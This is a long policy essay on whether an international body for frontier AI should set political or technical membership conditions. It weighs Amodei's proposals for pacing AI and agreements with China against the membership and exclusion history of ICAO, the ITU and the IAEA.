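The most discussed plan for going further comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American company that competes with Chinese developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democracies then coordinate limits on the pace of AI, and that they also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". The last step has four levels of ambition, none of which requires an authoritarian state to change its regime. This is notable because in June he had advocated a coalition of democracies, which Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* criticises as a closed group.

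The lowest level is a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons. A government or an independent laboratory could check part of this by asking the other country's released models for dangerous help and recording how often they refuse. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation of this kind in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help making bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Checking whether a state was using AI in a secret weapons programme would be much harder. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has never had an inspection system. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement of this sort "disconnected from reality".

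A narrower measure may be easier to check. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* recommends that both countries require companies that make custom DNA to check each order against databases of known pathogens and toxins. About 34 per cent of the world's providers are in China, so a rule that applied only in America would leave customers many other suppliers. Inspectors could test compliance by placing suspicious orders. The rule would also burden DNA companies rather than AI developers, which should make it easier for both governments to accept.

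The next level would require tests of powerful models before release. The Indian Express says the tests would cover cyberattacks, biological risks and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. Someone would have to confirm that the tests took place, that they were hard enough, and that the company released the same model it tested. Documents could establish much of this, but the quality of a test is difficult to judge without access to the model, and neither government is likely to hand its best unreleased models to the other.

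At the third level, the two countries would agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Amodei's model is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. Aditya Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that SALT limited missiles, which satellites can count, whereas nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. He points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. According to Sinha, Amodei concedes that limits on inputs such as computing power may be "gameable". SALT had that problem too, as both sides responded to the 1972 freeze on the number of launchers by fitting more warheads to each missile.

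Anthropic has since adopted a version that is easier to count. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), which draws on Reuters, adds that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would add at most 12 per cent to the cycle, and a 90-day wait up to 75 per cent. The real delay would be smaller because the company could keep using older models in the meantime.

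An inspector could check a waiting period by comparing two dates, the day the model was ready and the day it began work on its successor. Both would be in the company's internal records, so the inspector would need to be inside the company. The parties would also have to define "ready", or a company could start the waiting period early by declaring an unfinished model ready.

The highest level is a full pause. The parties would have to show that no large cluster in either country was training a frontier model, which would take something like the register and the inspections together, with very few gaps. Amodei considered such an agreement unlikely because it would be hard to verify. By November, he was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic has also said that a meaningful pause would need agreement among well-funded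 laboratories in several countries (quoted in CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

### The reaction in Beijing

Amodei published the first essay on 12 September, and the Chinese response came within two days. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of wanting to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reported.

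These remarks were mainly about another part of the essay, in which Amodei urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He argued that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would make it easier to negotiate limits later. The reported criticism doesn't reject testing before release or a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, and less than two weeks later China agreed to talks that may cover both subjects. It is reasonable to read the reaction as a rejection of the chip controls, which leaves China's position on the lower levels open.

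Sinha doubts that the chip controls would help. He applies a mathematical model of a two-country race, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the country behind speeds up. He argues that this outcome disappears if the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply is cut. A model with two players and four parameters can't settle American export policy, but it suggests that sharing evidence about accidents might do more for an agreement than Amodei's plan allows.

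Chinese officials also express fears about AI, though not always the same ones. The Korea Times reports on an essay that Chen Yixin, a senior security official, published the day after Amodei's. He warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten critical infrastructure and China's "political, institutional and ideological security". An American negotiator would probably accept an attack on a power grid as an incident worth reporting. If China also wanted the channel to cover AI-generated political criticism, the definition of an incident would no longer be purely technical.

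The other obstacle is China's position in the race. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. A speed limit that held both countries to the same pace while the United States was ahead would leave China permanently in second place.

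## How ICAO, the ITU and the IAEA treat regime type

China and the United States already belong to three technical organisations in the UN system that deal with technologies with military uses. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air travel. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinates radio frequencies and telecommunication standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes nuclear energy and checks that states don't divert it to weapons. None of the three requires applicants to be democracies, which makes them the obvious precedents for an AI body with technical conditions, although members of all three have at times excluded a government for political reasons.

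### Cooperation by task

The political scientist David Mitrany set out a theory of such organisations, known as functionalism, in a 1943 pamphlet, *A Working Peace System*. Many people then wanted the war to end in a federation of states, but Mitrany thought that governments would never agree on a federal constitution because they would have to settle their political quarrels first. He proposed giving each international task its own body, with only the powers the task needed and whichever members it concerned. Railways might need a continental body, whereas aviation and broadcasting would need a universal one. Governments that disagreed about politics could still agree on signals and timetables, and Mitrany hoped that the habit of working together would gradually make war less likely.

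Mitrany had studied peasant revolution in the Balkans between the wars. According to *David Mitrany and South-East Europe*, he found that neither capitalist nor Marxist economics applied outside urban industry, which may explain his impatience with plans that began from an ideology. *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998), an appreciation of his life and work, credits him with influencing the planners of the UN's specialised agencies. Sochor (1988), in *L’OACI au sein de l’ONU*, treats ICAO as a case history in functionalism. But the ITU is older than functionalism. Twenty European states, nearly all monarchies, founded it in 1865 to connect their telegraph lines.

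Mitrany's logic implies that a body for frontier AI needs the states that train and host the most capable models, however those states choose their leaders. But this assumes that people can separate the task from the politics. The American political scientist Inis Claude doubted this in the 1950s. The ITU's work also gives reason for doubt, since a plan for sharing out radio frequencies affects which countries' broadcasts reach which countries' citizens.

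### The admission rules

ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, sorted states by their part in the Second World War. Under Articles 91 and 92, as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1948), signatories could join by ratifying, and other UN members, states associated with them and wartime neutrals could join by notifying the US government, in both cases without a vote. Article 93 required the remaining states, chiefly the wartime enemies, to obtain the UN's approval, a four-fifths vote of ICAO's Assembly and the consent of any country they had attacked during the war. Italy joined this way in November 1947.

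These rules did not keep dictatorships out. Three of the first five states to ratify were dictatorships led by generals: Nicaragua, Paraguay and the Dominican Republic. North Korea has been a member since 1977. ICAO now has 193 members and lists only the Holy See and Liechtenstein as non-members.

Under Article 2 of the ITU's Constitution, any UN member may accede. A state outside the UN needs the approval of two-thirds of the ITU's members, but the article lists no criteria for that decision.

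The IAEA Statute of 1956 comes closest to setting a political condition. States that belonged to the UN or one of its specialised agencies could become founding members by signing within ninety days and then ratifying. Under Article IV, any later applicant needs a recommendation from the Board of Governors and approval from the General Conference, where every member has a vote. Both bodies must be satisfied that the applicant is able and willing to meet the obligations of membership, giving "due consideration" to whether it is able and willing to follow the purposes and principles of the UN Charter.

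The UN Charter's purposes include promoting respect for human rights without distinction of race, sex, language or religion. A member could therefore cite the Statute when objecting to an applicant's racial policies. It would be harder to object to one-party rule. The word "democracy" doesn't appear in the Charter, whose principles include the sovereign equality of states, and the Soviet Union was a founding member of both the UN and the IAEA.

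### Unwritten conditions and the 1948 opinion

Members of an organization may try to apply a political criterion even when its treaty contains none. The UN's members argued about this in 1947, after the Soviet Union said it would support Italy and Finland for membership only if the Western powers also accepted Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which the Court gave in *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948).

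The Court found five conditions in Article 4 of the Charter. An applicant must be a state, be peace-loving, accept the Charter's obligations, be able to carry them out, and be willing to do so. The Court held by nine votes to six that this list is exhaustive. A member may not make its consent depend on anything else, and it must consider each applicant separately. The majority reasoned that members could otherwise add conditions without limit, and the written ones would lose their significance.

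Four of the dissenters argued jointly that admission is a political decision. In their view, a state had to meet the five conditions, but members were not obliged to vote for every state that did and could weigh other considerations in good faith.

The two sides differ less in practice than they appear to. The majority allowed members to consider any factor they can reasonably and in good faith connect with the five conditions, which the Court itself called "very wide and very elastic". It also accepted that nobody can control a member's private reasons for its vote. A government that wants to keep a dictatorship out can argue that the applicant isn't peace-loving, or it can vote no without giving a reason. In December 1955 the UN admitted sixteen states, including Italy, Hungary and Spain, in a single bargain, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's insistence on considering each application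 separately. Lawyers still argue over the admission rules. Imseis's *On membership of the United Nations and the State of Palestine* critically examines how the UN handled Palestine's 2011 application.

The opinion is advisory and interprets only the Charter, but its reasoning could apply to an AI treaty with similar wording. If the treaty were open to any state that accepts inspection and is able and willing to allow it, a member that openly demanded elections as well would be adding a condition, and the applicant could cite the Court. The reasoning would help an applicant much less under the Council of Europe's AI convention, where any party can block an outsider. Drafters who want to rule out a political criterion therefore need a closed list of conditions, though even that can't stop a member from voting no without giving a reason.

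### When members shut a government out

Excluding an existing member is a harder test of neutrality, because the other members must act against a government that has accepted the rules. Six decisions against four governments show how they have done this.

| Decision | What members did | Legal ground | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, ICAO, 1947 | Approved an amendment to remove it | The amendment, not yet in force | Regime type and wartime help to the Axis |
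| South Africa, ITU, from 1965 | Barred it from a conference, later from all meetings | Conference resolutions | Conduct (apartheid) |
| South Africa, IAEA, 1977 | Gave its Board seat to Egypt | The Board's power to designate members | Conduct (apartheid) |
| South Africa, IAEA, 1979 | Rejected its delegates' credentials | Rules of procedure | Conduct (apartheid) |
| Israel, IAEA, 1982 | Rejected its delegates' credentials | Rules of procedure | Use of force against Iraq |
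| Russia, ICAO, 2022 | Did not re-elect it to the Council | An ordinary election | War in Ukraine |

Spain is the only one of the four whose critics explicitly demanded democracy. The UN General Assembly's *Relations of Members of the United Nations with Spain* (1946) recommended that the UN's agencies bar Franco's government. It called for a government based on the consent of the governed, with freedom of speech, religion and assembly and a prompt election. But the resolution, which passed by 34 votes to 6 with 13 abstentions, also listed Franco's actions in the Second World War, such as sending troops to fight the Soviet Union alongside Germany.

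The recommendation was embarrassing for ICAO because Spain's ratification of the Chicago Convention, on 5 March 1947, was the twenty-sixth, the number needed to bring the treaty into force. ICAO's first Assembly met two months later. ICAO records that the Assembly approved an agreement with the UN on 13 May. On the same day, the Assembly approved an amendment, Article 93 *bis*, under which a state automatically ceases to be a member of ICAO if the UN General Assembly has recommended debarring its government from UN agencies.

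However, the amendment needed 28 ratifications. According to the UK Treaty Series' *Protocol relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1961), the last of them came from the Ivory Coast on 20 March 1961, more than five years after Spain joined the UN. Spain therefore lost its place in practice in 1947 even though no expulsion clause was in force.

Comparing Spain with Portugal helps separate the objection to Franco's regime type from the objection to his record in the war. Salazar's dictatorship ratified the convention six days before Spain did, and ICAO kept Portugal as a member. Both countries had stayed formally neutral, but Portugal let the Allies use bases in the Azores. Franco's record in the war therefore probably mattered more than his regime type, despite the resolution's demands about elections.

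Franco never held a free election, but in November 1950 the General Assembly voted 38 to 10 to let UN agencies admit Spain again (Wanganui Chronicle, *U.N. Eases Some Of Restrictions On Franco Spain* (1950)). The Cold War had made his regime more useful to Washington. That autumn Spain sent a delegation to Montreal to arrange its entry into ICAO (*International Civil Aviation Organization* (1951)).

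South Africa's exclusion is harder to classify as a test of conduct or of regime type. Apartheid was a set of practices that critics attacked as racial discrimination, which makes this a conduct test. But apartheid also denied most South Africans the vote, so the government couldn't have ended it without changing the political system. Still, the critics weren't applying a general test of democracy, because one-party states without competitive elections also voted for the exclusion.

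The ITU's treaty had no clause on expulsion or suspension, but in 1965 the members' conference in Montreux resolved to exclude the South African delegation. In 1973 the members extended the ban to all ITU meetings. South Africa formally remained a member and regained full participation in 1994, after apartheid ended.

The IAEA's Board applied a technical criterion politically when it replaced South Africa with Egypt in June 1977. Article VI requires the Board to give seats to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology and, for any region without one of the ten, to that region's most advanced member. South Africa had held the African seat on this basis, and it was still plainly ahead of Egypt in nuclear technology, with its own uranium industry and enrichment plant.

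Two years later, at a conference in New Delhi, the members rejected the credentials of South Africa's delegates. Credentials are the papers that show whom a delegate represents, and checking them is normally a formality. The UN General Assembly had set the precedent in 1974, when its president ruled that rejecting South Africa's credentials meant refusing to let its delegation take part. The American representative objected that this bypassed the Charter's articles on suspension and expulsion, but the members upheld the ruling by 91 votes to 22, with 19 abstentions (*On the Degradation of the Constitutional Environment of the United Nations*). McWhinney (1976) explains in *Credentials of State Delegations to the U.N* that suspension and expulsion under those articles require a Security Council recommendation, which any permanent member can veto.

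No IAEA member has a veto, but suspending a member is still difficult. Article XIX allows suspension only if the member has persistently violated the Statute or an agreement made under it, the Board recommends suspension, and two-thirds of those voting agree. A simple majority can reject a delegation's credentials without finding a violation.

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor under IAEA safeguards. At the agency's General Conference in September 1982, a proposal to suspend Israel fell short of the required two-thirds majority. The members then rejected the Israeli delegates' credentials by 41 votes to 39, which needed only a simple majority. Suspension would have needed 54 of those 80 votes. Israel was a democracy, and the complaint was about an attack on a site that the agency inspected, so regime type was not at issue.

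Russia lost its seat on ICAO's Council in a regular election in October 2022, seven months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It received 80 votes and needed 86. The 36-member Council adopts the technical annexes to the Chicago Convention by a two-thirds vote, so a seat carries real influence. China, a one-party state, kept its seat in the same round. Russia had broken aviation rules by letting its airlines fly hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft under a second, Russian registration, so some governments may also have had a technical reason to withhold their votes.

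In *Outcasting the Aggressor*, the international lawyer Martina Buscemi describes the wider exclusion of Russia from international organisations as almost unprecedented, though partly comparable to the exclusion of apartheid South Africa. She examines whether exclusions are legal when an organisation's rules don't explicitly provide for them. The ICAO vote does not raise this legal problem, because no state has a right to win an election. Russia kept its membership and the duties that come with it.

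None of the four governments lost its place solely for being undemocratic. The agencies have been fairly neutral about regime type, but much less so about war and race.

### Did exclusion damage the technical work?

In *Chifley to Evatt*, a cable to his foreign minister, Australia's prime minister called it "certainly anomalous" to keep Spain out of a body concerned with air safety while members' airlines flew to and through Spanish territory (Chifley, 1947). His worry was reasonable, but he cited no accident or failed standard to show that excluding Spain had done harm.

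African broadcasting provides clearer evidence. In 1964 an ITU conference met to share out radio frequencies on the continent and broke down over the presence of South Africa and of Portugal, which still held colonies there. The dispute over whether to exclude the two governments delayed the plan until 1966, so keeping them in had a drawback too.

South Africa's nuclear programme is the most serious test of political membership criteria, because the country built nuclear weapons while IAEA members were shutting it out. The dates don't support the simple explanation that exclusion caused this, which would have been a strong argument against political criteria in an AI body. South Africa's leaders approved work on a nuclear explosive in 1974, and engineers had already prepared test shafts in the Kalahari Desert by the time the Board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt. Exclusion didn't end inspections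 either. The IAEA kept inspecting the reactors that foreign suppliers had sold on condition of safeguards. It had never had access to the pilot enrichment plant that produced the bomb material, because South Africa had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Losing the seat may still have made things worse. Waldo Stumpf, who later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, counted it among the events that deepened the country's isolation. As a South African official, he had an interest in that explanation, but a government with no voice in the agency could plausibly have seen less reason to open more plants to it.

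A threat of suspension seems to have had more effect. In 1987 the Board recommended suspending South Africa altogether. Just before the General Conference was due to vote, President P. W. Botha announced that he was willing to discuss joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the members postponed the decision. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, after it had dismantled six finished weapons. By then the Cold War was over, Cuban troops had left neighbouring Angola and apartheid was ending, so the threat was at most part of the reason.

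The exclusion of Israel's delegates did more immediate damage to the agency. The American delegation walked out, and the United States, which supplied about a quarter of the IAEA's budget, suspended its participation and payments for several months. The vote to exclude the delegates had passed by a margin of two. An AI body that depended on American or Chinese funds and computing power would be at least as vulnerable to a member suspending its support.

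### Politics inside the standards

Politics can affect what an organisation produces even when entry is open. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Two months earlier, the US government had put Dahua on a trade blacklist over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang.

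Companies can join the ITU's standards groups alongside governments. A company drafts a proposal, and engineers from governments and other companies revise it over a year or more before members approve or reject it. The finished standards are voluntary, but many developing countries adopt them as national policy because they can't afford to write their own. A company whose camera system already meets the standard then has an advantage when selling to city governments.

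A technical standard of this kind can specify how accurately a camera must match a face without specifying who may search the database or whether the police need a warrant. Most of the people who would raise those questions, such as privacy lawyers and human rights groups, don't attend the meetings. Functionalists would call the omission sensible, because warrants are a matter for each state. Critics would reply that the standard makes surveillance cheaper everywhere, including in states with no such safeguards. But other members could amend or oppose these proposals before they could become standards. If the ITU had excluded China, the companies could have sold the same cameras without its approval, and nobody else would have had a chance to change the specifications.

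Members also compete for control of the ITU. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes ITU leadership elections as increasingly contentious and predicts similar divisions over AI. In 2022 the American candidate for secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, beat Russia's Rashid Ismailov by 139 votes to 25.

### What carries over to AI

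Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI proposed a body like the IAEA for superintelligence in 2023, and other people suggested ICAO as a model. The Carnegie Endowment instead expected a patchwork of institutions, with universal membership for some tasks and small groups of like-minded or technically capable states for others.

ICAO works partly because its members all want safe, compatible air travel. A Chinese airliner that lands in Chicago needs the same signals and procedures as an American one, and a crash harms whoever is on board. The Chicago Convention also leaves out the most contentious uses of aircraft, so military rivals can still cooperate on airliners. It applies only to civil aviation, and under Article 89 it doesn't restrict what states do in war.

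Civil and military uses of frontier AI are harder to separate. A model that helps a bank find and fix security holes in its software can also find holes in another country's power grid. A treaty limited to civil AI would leave out much of what governments fear, while one that covered military AI would require them to expose systems they think they need. Governments share some interest in preventing accidents and keeping dangerous models from terrorists, and an AI body could begin there. But a government that expects a faster system to give it a military advantage may accept a higher risk of accidents than any airline would.

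The IAEA is a closer model for an AI body because nuclear technology, like AI, has both civilian and military uses. An enrichment plant can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. The IAEA's inspection agreements are separate from seats and credentials, so inspectors could keep visiting South African reactors after the members had rejected the country's delegates. An AI treaty could copy this separation, so that a state could lose its vote in a political quarrel while inspection of its data centres continued. It could also reserve board seats for the states with the most computing power, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. Egypt's appointment to the seat South Africa had held suggests that the treaty should publish the figures and rank states by formula, rather than let rivals judge who is most advanced. Undeclared facilities would still be a problem for inspectors.

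AI also differs from nuclear reactors in that it can help a government watch its citizens. This matters most if the body offers training or equipment, as WAICO's founders intend. Article III of the IAEA Statute forbids the agency to make its help subject to political conditions that are incompatible with the Statute, but the agency must also ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses the help for a military purpose. An AI body could adopt both rules and add mass surveillance to the forbidden uses. It would then restrict what members did with its equipment, whatever their regime type, but a state with plenty of its own chips could still use those for mass surveillance.

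## The case for political criteria

A government that watches its population with AI, and owns enough chips to do it without outside help, is the sort of applicant that supporters of political criteria most want to keep out. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI can make repression deeper and harder to reverse.
2. Membership of an international AI body gives a government technology, information, votes and standing.
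3. Democracies keep international commitments more reliably than other states do.
4. A body whose members have similar political systems can agree on stricter rules.
5. Entry should therefore depend on political criteria.

The claims about repression and the benefits of a seat are about protecting people from their own governments. Reliability and strict rules help the body work, so someone who cared only about safety could also support political criteria.

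### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei gives the fullest current version of this case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, three months before his plan for slowing AI down. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, so a country three years behind might be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He thinks it is important that the most powerful countries are democracies, all the more so because AI might also make autocracy permanent.

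Amodei therefore wants democracies to form a coalition around their common values. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment but deny both to adversaries. They would also coordinate their rules for testing AI models, defend one another against hostile AI, and cooperate on new medicines and unemployment. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would begin with "ideologically aligned democracies" and later admit less aligned states that were "prepared to meet the coalition's standards" in return for the benefits. He hopes the whole world will eventually join.

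Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like the ones Amodei recommends for the United States. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts, legislation and senior officials, and governments could not use fully autonomous weapons at home. Governments would also have to stop buying personal data in bulk from companies, and anyone facing government legal action would have a right to AI as capable as the government's. The United States doesn't yet meet this standard, since Amodei himself says American law still lets agencies buy such data and analyse it in bulk.

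The plan judges founders by their type of government and later applicants by their conduct, and its references to adversaries make geopolitical alignment a criterion too. An autocracy could in principle join later without holding an election. However, the rule on weapons would mean little in a one-party state, where courts and legislators answer to the ruling party. Amodei doesn't say who would judge whether an applicant had met the standards, or what would happen to a member that stopped meeting them.

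In his later essays, Amodei adds safety talks with China to his proposals but keeps the chip controls. In November he still wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He seems to want a political condition for joining the coalition and technical terms for agreements with states outside it, and the two are consistent.

Amodei also has a commercial stake, because the chip controls would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that the company had filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. On the other hand, Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, said that it had stopped serving companies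 with majority Chinese owners anywhere in the world, a policy that loses it customers.

### The techno-democracies and the Bletchley guest list

The idea predates Anthropic. In 2020, Jared Cohen, who then ran Google's Jigsaw unit, and Richard Fontaine, who heads the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed a "T-12" of democracies in *Uniting the Techno-Democracies*. Fontaine later joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, and Amodei thanks him for comments on the June essay, so the two proposals aren't fully independent.

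The T-12 would have consisted of the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Finland, Sweden, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, India and Israel. CNAS's *Unite technodemocracies* (2021) describes such countries as having advanced technology sectors, advanced economies and a commitment to liberal democratic values. Cohen and Fontaine wanted the group to be informal, with no secretariat, and to grow to about twenty members in five years. They were willing to work with autocracies on AI safety, but only to a limited extent. Unlike Amodei, they set no standard of conduct that an autocracy could meet to join, and they didn't aim for universal membership.

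Agreeing on a list was already hard. *Common Code*, a plan that CNAS (2020) published the same month, left India, Israel, Finland and Sweden off its list of core members and added Italy, the Netherlands and the EU. India is a particularly awkward case. Xavier notes in *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* that recent assessments find growing fault lines in its democracy and raise questions about the rule of law and civic rights.

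Small groups also leave out countries whose choices matter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?* objected that a club of ten or twelve would exclude "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil. Cohen and Fontaine had already named Brazil and Kenya as possible later members. But nobody founded the T-12, and in July 2026 Brazil and Indonesia signed up to WAICO.

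In 2023 Air Street Press, the publishing arm of a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argued against inviting China to the Bletchley summit. It said that China regulates AI mainly for political control and has a record of trying to subvert international bodies, and that the democracies hadn't yet agreed on what they wanted to govern. As evidence of that record, it cited market-opening promises that China made when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and that, in Air Street Press's view, it still hadn't kept. It also cited a Huawei proposal at the ITU for a new internet protocol, which would have let network operators see who was sending what to whom and block it.

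This position is more demanding than Amodei's or the T-12's because it applies even to guests at a two-day conference, who receive neither a vote nor chips. The examples also support it less strongly than Air Street Press intended. By its own account, the democracies blocked many of the Chinese efforts from inside the ITU, where China was also a member.

### Would AI make repression last?

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Amodei worries that a drone army would obey orders that soldiers might refuse, and that AI could infer each citizen's views from widely available data. A ruler with both would have fewer people to fear and would learn of any opposition sooner.

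The drone army is still speculation, but there is some evidence about surveillance. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese police purchases of facial recognition. They found that local governments bought more of it after unrest, and that weather that normally brought people out to protest had less effect in places that had bought more. This suggests that the technology works, at least against protests in a state that was already strong, but it doesn't show that such a regime would last forever.

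China bought all this without belonging to any international AI body, and refusing it membership wouldn't take any of it away, which is a difficulty for an entry rule. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* goes further and questions why the United States should fear repression within China unless China also threatened other countries. It warns of a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look like aggression to another and provoke an arms race.

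Supporters can answer that repression matters to the people living under it even if it threatens no one abroad, and that Amodei's coalition would withhold chips as well as membership. That is a fair reply, but it makes repression a better argument for export controls than for a membership condition, because a government could restrict chip sales to China while belonging to the same safety organisation.

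### What a seat does for an autocrat

The argument is stronger for poorer autocracies, which can't build advanced AI on their own. Membership might bring them equipment and training, and research on other organisations suggests that membership can help a ruler stay in power. Maria Debre's *Clubs of Autocrats* (2022) found that authoritarian governments tended to survive longer when they belonged to regional organisations with more authoritarian members.

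International organisations can help their members suppress opposition. In March 2011 Saudi and Emirati forces entered Bahrain under the banner of the Gulf Cooperation Council, which freed the monarchy's own forces to break up mass protests. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China and Russia, keeps a shared database on suspected terrorists, separatists and extremists, categories that governments can stretch to cover exiled critics. An AI body might share tools for identifying people online. Even a safety body would handle dangerous information, because a report that explains how a model broke into a power grid could help someone else do it.

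Debre's results don't prove that the organisations kept autocrats in power, since secure autocrats may find it easier to join them. More importantly, she studied clubs of autocrats, and a body with many democratic members might have the opposite effect. Jon Pevehouse found in 2002 that regional organisations with mostly democratic members helped bring about transitions to democracy. If both findings are right, refusing an autocracy could do harm by leaving it with only clubs of autocrats to join.

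One reply is that an autocracy can already join WAICO. Joining a second body, one with democratic members, would give it more respectability and perhaps equipment. Membership would add pressure to reform only if the democracies used their position to ask for changes.

### Do democracies keep their commitments?

Supporters usually argue that democracies are more trustworthy because voters can punish a leader who breaks a promise and independent courts can hold a government to a treaty. Research only partly supports this. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that democracies were less likely than other states to break alliance commitments in wartime, but Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch found in 2004 that democracies were less reliable allies than other states.

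The evidence on economic agreements is also mixed. Kiesow Cortez, reviewing this literature, cites one study in which democracies were more likely to make preferential trade agreements and another in which they were less likely to keep a monetary one. The monetary study, Simmons's *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade without the Fund's approval. An elected government in an economic crisis probably faces strong pressure to break that promise.

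In a companion article, *The Legalization of International Monetary Affairs*, Simmons found that governments were more likely to keep their commitments when they valued the rule of law at home and when others in their region kept theirs. The rule-of-law finding fits the argument about courts better than the argument about voters, and suggests that a body interested in reliability should look first at an applicant's courts and then at its elections.

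Jana von Stein then questioned whether the IMF commitment had changed anyone's behaviour, since the states that signed might have kept their payments free anyway. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* she used a statistical method that accounts for states' reasons for signing, including those researchers can't observe, and found that the commitment itself had little effect. If the same is true of AI agreements, choosing members carefully matters a great deal, because signing won't make an unreliable state reliable. But her result doesn't show that democracy is the quality to look for.

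Autocracies also differ from one another. Chyzh (2014) divided them into types and found that most had institutional constraints that could make their promises credible. The exception was "bossism", in which one person dominates a ruling party. Earlier researchers may have found a democratic advantage partly because they treated all autocracies alike. China's collective leadership after Mao would count as one of the more constrained types, but that classification has been much harder to defend since Xi Jinping had the presidential term limit abolished in 2018. Chyzh's finding may therefore be less reassuring about China than it first appears.

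Stuenkel (2013), in *Are liberal democracies better global citizens than autocracies?*, calls the evidence mixed and notes that few studies can isolate regime type as the reason a state obeys international law. That is still a reasonable summary. None of these studies concerns AI, and a state's record on currency payments is a poor guide to what it would do with a technology that might decide a war.

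Elections can also undo a democracy's commitments. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme. In 2018, while IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits, the United States withdrew because its new president disliked the deal. Supporters of political criteria might reply that a democracy at least withdraws openly. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. An AI body could respond to an open withdrawal but not to a violation it didn't know about, so the risk of secret cheating may be the better reason to prefer democracies.

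### Are similar states stricter?

Suppose five states are willing to make developers wait before releasing a new model. Two would accept a wait of up to 90 days, two would accept up to 60, and the fifth would accept only 14. If all five must agree, the rule will be 14 days. If the first four set up the body alone, they can agree on 60 days and then offer the fifth membership on those terms. The fifth will join if it thinks membership is worth an extra 46 days of delay.

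George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom formalized this in 1998, arguing that a group that starts with its most eager members and admits others gradually can end up with deeper cooperation than one that admits everyone at the start. Amodei's plan to expand step by step relies on similar reasoning, although he doesn't cite them. Gradual expansion works less well if the newcomer gets a veto, because the fifth state could then block any later move from 60 days to 90.

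The states in this example differ in how much delay they will accept, and the strict ones need not be democracies. Real democracies disagree a good deal about AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. The EU has binding rules for the largest models, but the US government has spent much of 2026 gathering signatures for a statement against strict regulation.

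Stuenkel gives an older example from the OECD, whose mostly liberal members struggled for years to reach a multilateral agreement on investment. He suggests they may have failed because they were liberal, since their governments had to respond to pressure from domestic and international groups. At the launch of *Common Code*, Fontaine raised a related objection to his own idea when he said that democracies might have too little in common on data privacy or free speech (CNAS, *Transcript from Common Code*, 2020). He thought the objection was not strong enough because competition with autocracies made cooperation so urgent.

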